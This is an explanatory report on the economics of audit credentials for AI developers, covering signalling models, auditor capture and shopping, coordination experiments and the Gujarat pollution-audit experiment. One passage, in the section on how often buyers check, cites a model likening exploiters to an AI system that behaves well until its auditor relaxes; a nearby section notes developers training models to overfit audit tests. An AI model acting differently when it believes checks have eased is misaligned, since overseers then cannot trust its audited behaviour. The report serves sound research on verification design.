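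The calculation assumes that audits are accurate and report an exact score, that all developers face the same cost, and that buyers know all this and draw the right conclusion from silence. Real buyers may misread silence, since a developer can refuse an audit because it fears leaks. The calculation also assumes that buyers pay the full value of quality, which is especially doubtful for safety because much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people. If buyers pay for only half of the quality, the threshold doubles to 4*c*. An audit that costs 0.1 then attracts 60% of developers instead of 80%, and one that costs 0.25 attracts none.

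The average price here stays at 0.5 whether or not anyone gets audited, so developers as a group lose whatever they spend on audits. An audit is useful to society only if it changes what people do, for instance if a hospital avoids a dangerous model or a developer makes its model safer. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose its quality. They find that a certifier (a body that issues credentials) gives the seller more reason to provide high quality, but less than it would have if buyers could see quality for themselves. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification may also cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse and leave society considerably worse off. In AI, small developers whose models are safe enough might lose their market because they can't afford the audit.

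### When holders stay honest

Let *s* be what a holder saves by secretly doing less of the safety work behind its credential, *p* the chance that the scheme catches it, and *V* the value of the credential, which it forfeits if caught. Honesty pays when the expected loss *pV* is at least as large as the saving, or

*p* ≥ *s*/*V*.

If cheating saves a holder 2 and getting caught means losing a credential worth 10, the scheme must catch at least one cheat in five. If the credential is worth 40, catching one in 20 is enough. If it's worth only 1.5, even certain detection won't deter cheating. This is a problem for a new credential that few buyers recognise, because the threat of losing it is weakest while it is still building a reputation.

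The condition also assumes that the scheme's operators withdraw the credential whenever they catch a developer cheating. They may hesitate to do so if the scheme depends on fees from a few large developers. If they withdraw it in only half of the cases they discover, they have to discover twice as many to meet the condition.

A valuable credential therefore needs fewer checks on its holders, but it is also more tempting to obtain by fraud. Suppose a developer that can't meet the standard can doctor its test logs at a cost of 1. If the auditor notices, the developer pays a fine of 5. Otherwise, it gets a credential worth *V*. If the auditor detects the fraud with probability *d*, the developer earns (1 − *d*)*V* − 5*d* − 1 on average, so fraud isn't profitable when *d* is at least (*V* − 1)/(*V* + 5).

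| Value of the credential (*V*) | Detection rate that keeps holders honest (*s* = 2) | Detection rate that deters fraud in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | 10% | 76% |
| 40 | 5% | 87% |

The two columns move in opposite directions because a holder that cheats risks losing *V*, while an applicant that would have failed anyway loses nothing by being refused a credential. Penalties for deceiving the auditor should therefore grow with the value of the credential. If the fine always equals *V*, a detection rate of 50% is enough at every value in the table. A scheme that has passed its tipping point could therefore make fewer checks on existing holders and spend the money on examining applicants more closely.

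Developers can also defeat an audit without forging anything. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists "overfitting to audits" among the limits of auditing. A developer that knows roughly what the tests contain can train its model to do well on them without making it much safer. Fines wouldn't deter this if the rules allowed it, so the auditor would have to keep changing the tests.

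### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The models so far assume that the auditor reports what it finds. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) lets the certifier choose what to reveal. He finds that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to disclose only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus.

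The earlier numbers help explain this surprising result. Suppose checking costs the certifier nothing and it charges a fee. If it publishes exact scores, the fee works like the cost *c*. Its most profitable fee is 0.25, which half the developers pay, so it earns 0.125 per developer. If it instead publishes only a pass or a fail, with a pass mark of *t*, developers that pass are worth (1 + *t*)/2 on average and the others *t*/2, a difference of 0.5 for any pass mark. The certifier can therefore charge almost 0.5 under any standard, and a lower standard brings in more customers. With a pass mark close to zero, nearly every developer pays, and the certifier earns almost 0.5 per developer, four times as much as with exact scores. Buyers learn almost nothing, but developers still pay because buyers would assume the worst about any developer that didn't.

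Developers buy such a credential only if they expect others to buy it. Suppose the pass mark is 0.2 and the fee is 0.4. If every developer above the mark has the credential, holders sell at 0.6 and the others at 0.1, so the credential is worth the fee. If nobody has it, the first developer to get it would raise its price only from 0.5 to 0.6, which is less than the fee. As in the five-developer example, universal adoption and no adoption are both stable, even though this credential tells buyers very little.

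Pass/fail labels are common. *Coarse Grades* reports that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, the body behind the UL mark, typically keep exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy it uses. Pass/fail labels don't prove that the certifier is exploiting anyone, since a simple mark is easier to read and exact results from a frontier AI audit could help attackers. But Lizzeri's model gives buyers a reason to ask who chose the pass mark and how the certifier earns its money.

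Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal quality fully. If a rival offers exact scores for a fee of 0.1, a developer with a quality of 0.9 keeps 0.8, compared with almost nothing under the monopolist's scheme. The best developers switch, which lowers the average quality of those still using the pass/fail mark, so the next best follow. Competition between certifiers thus causes unravelling again, but only if every certifier reports truthfully.

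### Bribes and auditor shopping

An auditor can be tempted to sell a favourable result, a practice economists call *capture*. In Roland Strausz's 2005 model of honest certification, the risk of losing future business gives the auditor a reason to refuse. In this model, honest certification requires high fees and favours a single large certifier.

Suppose each audit brings a profit of 0.1 a year, auditors value next year's profit at 0.9 times this year's, and a corrupt auditor loses all its business from the following year on. A single auditor that handles all five developers has future business worth 4.5. If five auditors have one developer each, each auditor's future business is worth only 0.9. A bribe of 1 would then tempt any of the five but not the single auditor. If the auditors cut their fees to compete, they have even less to lose. However, a single auditor that took bribes of 1 from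 all five developers at once would collect 5, which is more than the 4.5 it would lose.

How much a credential reveals also affects the incentive for bribery. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that in Lizzeri's setting nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing. But if quality depends on developers' effort, such a certifier gives them no reason to make any. The paper finds that some noise in the results can help if it makes honest certification more attractive to high-quality producers.

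Auditor shopping can undermine a credential even without bribery. Suppose sound developers always pass, and an honest auditor mistakenly passes a faulty developer 20% of the time. A faulty developer that can try three auditors and publish only the result it likes will get a pass 49% of the time. With five auditors, the figure is 67%. If half of all developers are faulty, about 17% of credentials go to faulty developers when each developer gets one attempt, and 40% do when each gets five, even though no auditor has become more lenient. The calculation assumes that auditors' errors are independent, so the diversity of methods that made a second audit valuable helps a faulty developer here.

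Auditors may also become more lenient once they notice that lenient auditors get more business. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to the independent verification organisation (IVO) laws that several American states have considered, under which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut's pilot programme allows up to five IVOs.

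With only one certifier, developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, but the certifier can charge a lot and reveal little, and buyers have no second opinion. Having several certifiers may give buyers more information at a lower price, but it lets developers look for the easiest one. A scheme can combine the two arrangements, as in the Northlake example, by accrediting several auditors and assigning them to developers itself for a fixed fee. If it also publishes every audit that a developer starts, including those the developer abandons or fails, anyone can see when a pass came after four failures. Fixed fees remove one reason for auditors to improve, however, so the scheme would have to reward good work in some other way.

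### Paying auditors to look hard

One way to reward auditors is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) tests this in a model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, where the companies compete in a race like the one in Han and colleagues' model of pledges. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools. Those that invest are high-quality auditors, which earn 1 less than low-quality ones but catch 60% of unsafe companies instead of none. The government requires companies to use an auditor but can't tell the two kinds apart. Companies can tell, and may choose to be safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

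The model compares the bounty with what Bova calls a *vigilant* incentive, in which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 in both cases, the auditors earn the following:

| What companies do | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
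|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, auditors earn more from low quality in every row. Raising the bounty to 2 would make high quality worthwhile while all companies are unsafe, but once the companies respond by behaving safely, good auditors have nobody to catch and stop investing in quality. Bova finds that bounties barely change the companies' behaviour, and that combining them with the vigilant incentive weakens that incentive.

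The vigilant incentive favours high-quality auditors in the last row, where good auditing keeps companies safe, as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 here. But when companies are always safe, auditors grow complacent, because a low-quality auditor keeps the payment and avoids the extra cost. When companies are always unsafe, even a good auditor misses too many of them and loses too much of its payment, so improvement starts slowly. A payment above about 2.8 would remove this second problem, but Bova warns that very generous payments also bring the over-regulation that worries Han and colleagues.

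In the model, the government always discovers the faults that auditors miss, which is a weak assumption for AI. If it discovers only a fraction *q* of them, a low-quality auditor keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the payment *G* has to satisfy *Gq* > 1. *G* must then be above 2 if half of the missed faults are discovered, and above 10 if one in ten is. A chatbot's false advice may be discovered within weeks, but an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon might not be discovered until someone uses it. Taking back the auditor's fee at that point would do little to make up for the harm.

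Bova reports that having only ten auditors doesn't change the results, but that having about ten AI companies weakens the benefits of the incentives, which matters because frontier AI has few companies. The simulations also assume that companies learn by imitating successful rivals, and an earlier version of the paper, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), notes that large firms may look further ahead and imitate less. The case against bounties would hold without imitation, since far-sighted companies would also behave well in front of a good auditor and badly in front of a poor one. But it assumes that companies know which kind of auditor they face. If they couldn't tell, some would probably risk behaving badly, and bounty hunters could still catch them.

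### Buyers who check the checkers

Buyers could discipline auditors directly by ignoring credentials from those with a bad record. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators, which may be private audit firms, decide whether to pay for proper enforcement.

Let *x* be the share of users who adopt AI, *z* the share of regulators who enforce the rules, *u* the penalty for unsafe development and *c_P* the extra cost of safety. A developer does better to be safe when

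*uxz* > *c_P*.

This is the honesty condition in another form, with *xz* as the chance that the penalty applies. In the paper's main examples, the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so *xz* has to be above one third.

In the basic version, *z* falls to zero because regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce, so they save the cost of enforcement. Harsher penalties for developers change nothing because nobody imposes them. Users still adopt unsafe AI unless it does them net harm.

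Alalawi and colleagues then reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, and in some of their simulations this sets off an endless cycle. With everyone using AI, a net reward of 1.5 per catch and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators enforce only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers are safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Once most developers are safe, regulators stop enforcing and developers become unsafe again. Bova's bounties have the same weakness, although here the reward at least brings periods of safety.

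In the last version, users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is good. A regulator that cuts corners now loses its funding, which is 4 per user who adopts. If enforcement costs 0.5, it is worthwhile for the regulator once one user in eight is willing to adopt on these terms, even when there are no unsafe developers left to catch. The simulations then settle on safe AI that people use. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator that enforces loses money even if every user adopts, so discerning users aren't enough to make enforcement worthwhile. Their caution can even leave them worse off, because they refuse AI that would have been useful despite being unsafe.

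For a shared credential, this suggests publishing each auditor's record as well as each developer's. But the model assumes that users have accurate information about regulators. A hospital that can't judge an AI model may not be able to judge a firm that audits AI models either, so an accreditor might have to judge the auditor for it.

### How often buyers need to look

People don't use even good information if it takes too much effort to consult. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and each check of the developer's behaviour lowers their payoff. Some users always adopt the developer's AI, some never do, and others check and respond to what they find. One type of user checks every time until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, then only occasionally.

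The model has three lasting outcomes: developers make unsafe AI and nobody uses it, they make unsafe AI and everybody uses it, or they make safe AI and everybody uses it. The third requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks that cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally. If unsafe AI does net harm to users and the penalty is large enough, the first and third outcomes are both stable, so a market can stay in the first even though the rules would support safe AI.

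Users' checks can partly replace a penalty. In one set of simulations, where safety costs developers 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1, developers still become safe when checks cost users very little. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers take advantage, and adoption collapses. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 per round from either, so being safe is more profitable if just over 11% of adopting users check. However, each user would rather leave the checking to others.

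A shared credential could make checks very easy, since a buyer would just have to look up a developer in a register. But the buyer would learn only what the auditor concluded, whereas a check in the model reveals what the developer actually did.

Developers in this model are also either always safe or always unsafe, so none of them can build up trust and then exploit it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), an earlier model of trust between equal partners, includes players who do this. Players who cooperate and keep checking occasionally after coming to trust a partner still do well against them. The paper likens the exploiters to an AI system that behaves until its auditor relaxes, and treats the cost of checking as the cost of auditing the system. By the same reasoning, a scheme should keep making some unannounced checks on developers with a perfect record.

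### Who pays for enough checking

Whoever pays for verification still receives only part of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues consider companies that deploy AI systems and decide how much to spend on verifying them. Each company's effort also helps the others by producing tools, precedents and shared knowledge, and each company bears only a fraction of the harm its systems cause. It stops verifying when the next unit of effort costs more than its own share of the harm prevented, even though more verification would still be worthwhile for society.

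In an invented example, *v* units of verification cost *v*²/2 and prevent harm worth 10*v*. The net benefit to society peaks at 50, with 10 units. A company that bears a fifth of the harm chooses only 2 units, which reduces society's net benefit to 18. Its verification falls toward zero as its share of the harm shrinks. Catalini and colleagues describe this part of their paper as a sketch and leave the full formal treatment for a later version. Nobody has measured what share of the harm AI companies bear. The direction of the result is much less doubtful than its size, since companies verify too little whenever verification is costly and some of the harm falls on others.

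The same shortfall would weaken a shared credential. Buyers who bear little of the harm will pay little extra for a developer that has the credential, which reduces its value to the developer, *V*. If *V* is 10 when buyers bear all the harm, and falls in proportion to their share, it is 2 when they bear a fifth. If cheating saves a developer 2, the scheme would then have to catch every cheat to keep its holders honest. If buyers bear less than a fifth, no amount of checking would be enough without a further penalty.

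## Laboratory experiments on coordination

A model can show that universal adoption and no adoption of a credential are both stable, but which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the others to do. Coordination experiments test those expectations by having people play a game for real money, usually several times, and recording which stable outcome the group reaches.

### The minimum-effort game

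In the *minimum-effort game*, each player privately picks a number from 1 to 7, which stands for how much care they take. A player's earnings depend on that number and on the lowest number anyone in the group picked. In the version that Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used, a player who picks *x* when the lowest number is *m* earns, in dollars,

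0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*x*.

Each player earns $0.90 if everyone picks 7 and $0.30 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while another picks 1 loses $0.30. Any outcome where all players pick the same number is an equilibrium. If everyone is at 7, for example, a player who drops to 6 saves $0.10 in effort but loses $0.20 because the group's minimum falls.

A shared credential resembles this game if one holder's accident discredits all the holders. Suppose the least careful of five holders releases a model that helps criminals shut down a port, and buyers conclude that the credential means nothing. The other four then lose most of what they paid for. The resemblance is weaker if buyers can tell careful holders from careless ones, or if the scheme withdraws a careless holder's credential before an accident. It is also weak where the credential's value depends on how many developers hold it,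 as in the five-developer example, because a developer that stays out doesn't destroy that value for the rest.

The game also leaves out secret cheating, because no player gains by being less careful than the rest. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether rivals can come to rely on one another, but little about how to keep them honest.

### How many founders

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the game with seven groups of 14 to 16 people. After the third round, the minimum was 1 in every group. When the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. Weber collects the results of this experiment and several later ones, as they stood in the fifth round:

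| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players can see which outcome is best but don't know what the others will do. This problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks the others are too. Picking 1 earns $0.30 for certain, and picking 7 earns $0.90 if everyone else picks 7 and −$0.30 otherwise, so 7 is better on average only if the chance that everyone else picks it is above 50%. If the others choose independently, the required confidence in each other player is 50% in a pair, 84% in a group of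 five and 95% in a group of 15.

This favours starting a credential with few founders, but there must be enough of them to sustain it. In the five-developer example with *g* = 0, three founders can sustain the credential but two can't. The best founding group is therefore probably the smallest one that can sustain the credential on its own, or an even smaller one with a sponsor to cover its losses. The drop from 86% to 18% between pairs and groups of three suggests that adding even one founder can make coordination much harder.

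### Adding members

Weber suspected that many large groups that work well had started small. He first had five groups of 12 students play together from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 in all five. In 12 other sessions, two students played by themselves for several rounds and the rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. Newcomers saw the minimum from every earlier round in nine of these sessions and no earlier results in the other three.

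With the history, three of the nine groups kept a minimum of 7 as they grew to 12 members. Two more held a minimum of 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size, and the other four ended at 1. Without the history, the minimum had fallen to 1 in all three groups by the time they had eight members. In each of those three groups, at least six of the ten newcomers picked a number below 7 in their first round, so the failures weren't due to one unusually cautious person.

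The samples are small. Weber compares whole sessions, as is proper when group members influence one another, and finds only weak statistical evidence that the groups with a history did better than those that started large (p < 0.1, one-tailed). The direction of the result is plausible, however, since a newcomer who has seen ten rounds of 7 has good reason to expect another.

A credential scheme could apply this by admitting developers one or two at a time and showing each applicant the founders' full record of audits, repairs and withdrawals. A public register that lists only current holders would be more like the sessions without a history, because a newcomer couldn't tell how seriously the others had taken their obligations.

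In one session, the minimum fell by 1 when new people joined, and players began to expect this, so they lowered their numbers in advance. If a credential scheme relaxes its standard to attract its fourth member, existing holders may expect it to do the same for the fifth. In a separate experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide how quickly each group grew. All four managers added people too quickly at first and saw the minimum fall. Two then started over more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7. The people who run a credential scheme would probably also be tempted to add members too quickly, since a long list of members looks like success.

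In Weber's sessions, the schedule determined who joined and when. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) instead tested a version of the game in which players could leave their groups, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Large groups that coordinated well came to dominate in most of the communities studied. Small seed groups formed first, kept their effort at the maximum and did not panic when it briefly dipped. Players who had held back eventually joined them. This is encouraging for a voluntary credential, as long as each new holder makes it more valuable to the others. It also suggests that founders should agree in advance how they will respond to a member's first failure.

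### Temporary rewards

Van Huyck and colleagues' large groups couldn't raise the minimum again once it had reached 1. Weber suggests a temporary change in payoffs as one way to recover, and Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested this with groups of four in *A Change Would Do You Good*. The reward for coordinating was low at first, and most groups settled on little effort. Effort rose when the experimenters increased the reward, but large increases worked no better than small ones. When the experimenters later reduced the reward for groups that had reached high effort, behaviour changed little.

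This is the best experimental support for a temporary subsidy for early holders. It also suggests that a sponsor with a fixed budget should make the subsidy visible and offer it to all developers at once, rather than spend it all on a large payment to one, because each developer has to believe that the others will respond. But Brandts and Cooper's players still had a reason to coordinate after the reward fell. The five developers have such a reason at *g* = 0.5 but not at *g* = 1.

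### Talking first

Most of these experiments did not let players talk, but developers can make announcements. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested whether non-binding announcements help players coordinate. In one of their games, a cautious choice earned a player 800 points whatever the other player did. An ambitious choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so a player had to be at least 80% sure that the other would make it for the risk to be worthwhile. Without messages, nearly everyone made the cautious choice. Both players made the ambitious choice a little over half the time when one of them could announce a choice first, and about nine times in ten when both could.

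A developer that is alone in announcing it will adopt a credential tells its rivals something about its plans but learns nothing about theirs. Developers that want to reassure one another should therefore announce their plans together.

When developers disagree about which standard to use, an announcement from one side works better than announcements from both. In an earlier experiment by the same four economists, pairs of players wanted to make the same choice but each preferred a different one, like the supporters of standards A and B. The pairs matched about half the time without messages and about 95% of the time when only one player could announce a choice. When both announced at once, they did only slightly better than with no messages, since each tended to announce their own favourite. A government agency or respected developer that publishes a standard first may therefore help companies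 agree more than a joint consultation in which every company submits its own draft.

Results for larger groups are mixed. Blume and Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine exchange costless messages about their intended choices, and found that the groups could quickly reach the best outcome even in the minimum-effort game. But when Weber, Rottenstreich, Camerer and Knez (2001) had one randomly chosen leader urge a large group to pick high numbers, the appeal generally failed. This may be because each player heard from all the others in the first experiment but from only one person in the second. If so, a speech by a minister or chief executive would be much less effective than a statement from each developer.

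The order of messages may also matter. Cooper and Kühn conjecture that a single round of simultaneous messages does little to help people reach an agreement, because nobody can respond, and that taking turns should make it easier. For a shared audit credential, this would favour circulating a draft commitment that each company signs or amends in turn, then announcing it jointly.

### Paying for a place

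In an experiment that closely resembles the purchase of a credential, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the nine places in a coordination game to a group of 18 people before each round. Earnings depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum. Bidding raised the price until players could recover it only if the group reached the best outcome, and the groups then reached it. Everyone could see the price, and anyone who had paid it presumably expected the others to aim for that outcome.

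A public, non-refundable entry fee might similarly reassure founders, since a developer that expected the credential to fail would be unlikely to pay it. The refund in the five-developer example partly conflicts with this. It makes joining less risky but also lets a doubtful developer sign up without showing confidence in the others. A scheme could get some of both benefits by refunding the fee only if too few developers join, and never to a developer that joins and later leaves.

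The auction also selected the most optimistic people, while a credential scheme would have to persuade pessimists. The experiment had no auditor, buyers or hidden quality, so it can't show whether developers would pay for an honest audit when a lenient one costs the same.

### Speed against safety

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a race like the one in Han and colleagues' model of pledges. Participants played in pairs, each acting for a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

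A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. The risk was half as large for a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time, and the loser faced no risk. In total, 340 people completed the experiment.

The table shows the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, alongside what participants did. The earnings are calculated from the paper's formulas.

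| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 56% |

A player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival earns about 5. At 60% and 90%, each player therefore does best by matching the rival's choice, which makes this a coordination game like adopting a credential at *g* = 0. At 90%, two Safe players earn more than eight times as much as two Unsafe ones. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%, and no less often than at 60%.

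Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and whether those who like gambling would be less careful. Neither was true. They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe.

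The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the relationship is only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It disappears or reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The paper acknowledges that these later analyses can't establish causes.

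How players responded to their rivals is more relevant to the design of a credential. These players saw exactly what their rival had done in each round, which is more than any audit is likely to reveal, and they still often failed to settle on Safe. Information about rivals can therefore make developers less careful as well as more careful. It would help if the first thing developers learned about one another was favorable, for example if the scheme's founding members all passed a first audit before any of them made a public commitment.

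The experiment didn't let players pledge, pay for an audit or punish each other, so it can't show whether a credential would have helped. Players could also choose between only two speeds. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories that must spend a larger share of their computing power on safety race faster, which offsets part of the benefit.

### Language models as players

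Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as players instead. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Whether a researcher concludes that AI developers are cautious or reckless could therefore depend on which model is used.

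The choices also depend heavily on the instructions. Telling a model that its executive likes risk, rather than avoids it, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to choices in the race. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how the race stood after a move only 22% of the time. Stronger models might do better, but a sensible-looking series of choices doesn't prove that a model has followed the game.

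In other games, language models differ from people in ways that would mislead someone designing a credential. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to choose consistently high numbers in minimum-effort games, so they largely avoid the coordination failure seen in large groups of people. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* estimates that GPT-4o is nearly three times as averse as people to earning more than its partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation also varies by provider and model generation, so a result may not hold for the next release.

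A company's decisions come from executives, investors and lawyers who bear real consequences and disagree among themselves. Prompting a language model to act for a company doesn't reproduce those consequences or disagreements. Language models may still help researchers find confusing instructions before they run an experiment with people.

### Students and companies

A sceptic could object that students playing for 90 cents a round reveal little about how a few companies with lawyers and shareholders would behave. The exact percentages certainly shouldn't be applied to AI developers, because players in these games decide again every few minutes, nearly all are in the same position, and none risks losing a company.

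The effect of group size holds fairly well despite the objection, because it follows from the structure of the game. If every payment in Weber's game were ten million times larger, a player that weighs gains and losses equally would still need to be 84% confident in each of four others. A company that could not survive the loss would need to be even more confident. However, companies decide in teams, and *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) found that teams coordinate more efficiently than individuals.

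Being able to sign contracts changes the coordination problem more than having large sums at stake does. Companies can sign a contract that takes effect only once a stated number of them have joined, which removes most of the uncertainty that kept the large groups from coordinating. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens if developers adopt a credential one by one without an agreement. Weber's finding about history probably also matters less for companies, since they can investigate a scheme before joining, but only if the scheme keeps records they can see.

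Experiments of this kind cannot settle whether a temporary subsidy would be enough, because shareholders may value a lead over rivals far more than a participant values a £2 prize. Participants in the minimum-effort game also gain equally when the group does well, whereas the most advanced developer may have the most to lose from an audit that delays its next model.

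## Field evidence on auditors paid by those they audit

Working auditors and their clients have real businesses to lose, unlike students in a laboratory. The most informative study of them is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), conducted in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the effects on the audits and the pollution.

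### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor makes three visits of about a day each, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

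But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

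The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other 233 and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund. Engineering colleges, which never competed to audit these factories, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

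Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories that chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' figures under both systems with a separate measurement of the same pipe or chimney.

| | Factory chooses and pays | Researchers assign and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
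| Airborne particles: colleges' readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Some auditors were evidently inventing figures low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many factories as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

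The terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the character of the auditor, because the improvement appeared even within the same firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them to the factory than when the factory had hired them.

Factories with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit. The share of readings within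 the limits hardly changed.

This estimate is less certain than the effect on false reports. It falls to about 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

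More frequent inspections had less effect than the audit reform. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes a second experiment on an overlapping set of factories, which roughly doubled government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary results showed no clear effect on pollution. The comparison with the audit reform is loose, because several steps separated an inspection from any penalty. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a scheme by how many checks it makes.

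The audit reform also seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they acknowledge that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change mattered most

The researchers introduced random assignment, fixed pay and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Testing every combination of these three changes and the later bonus would have meant splitting the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small for clear results.

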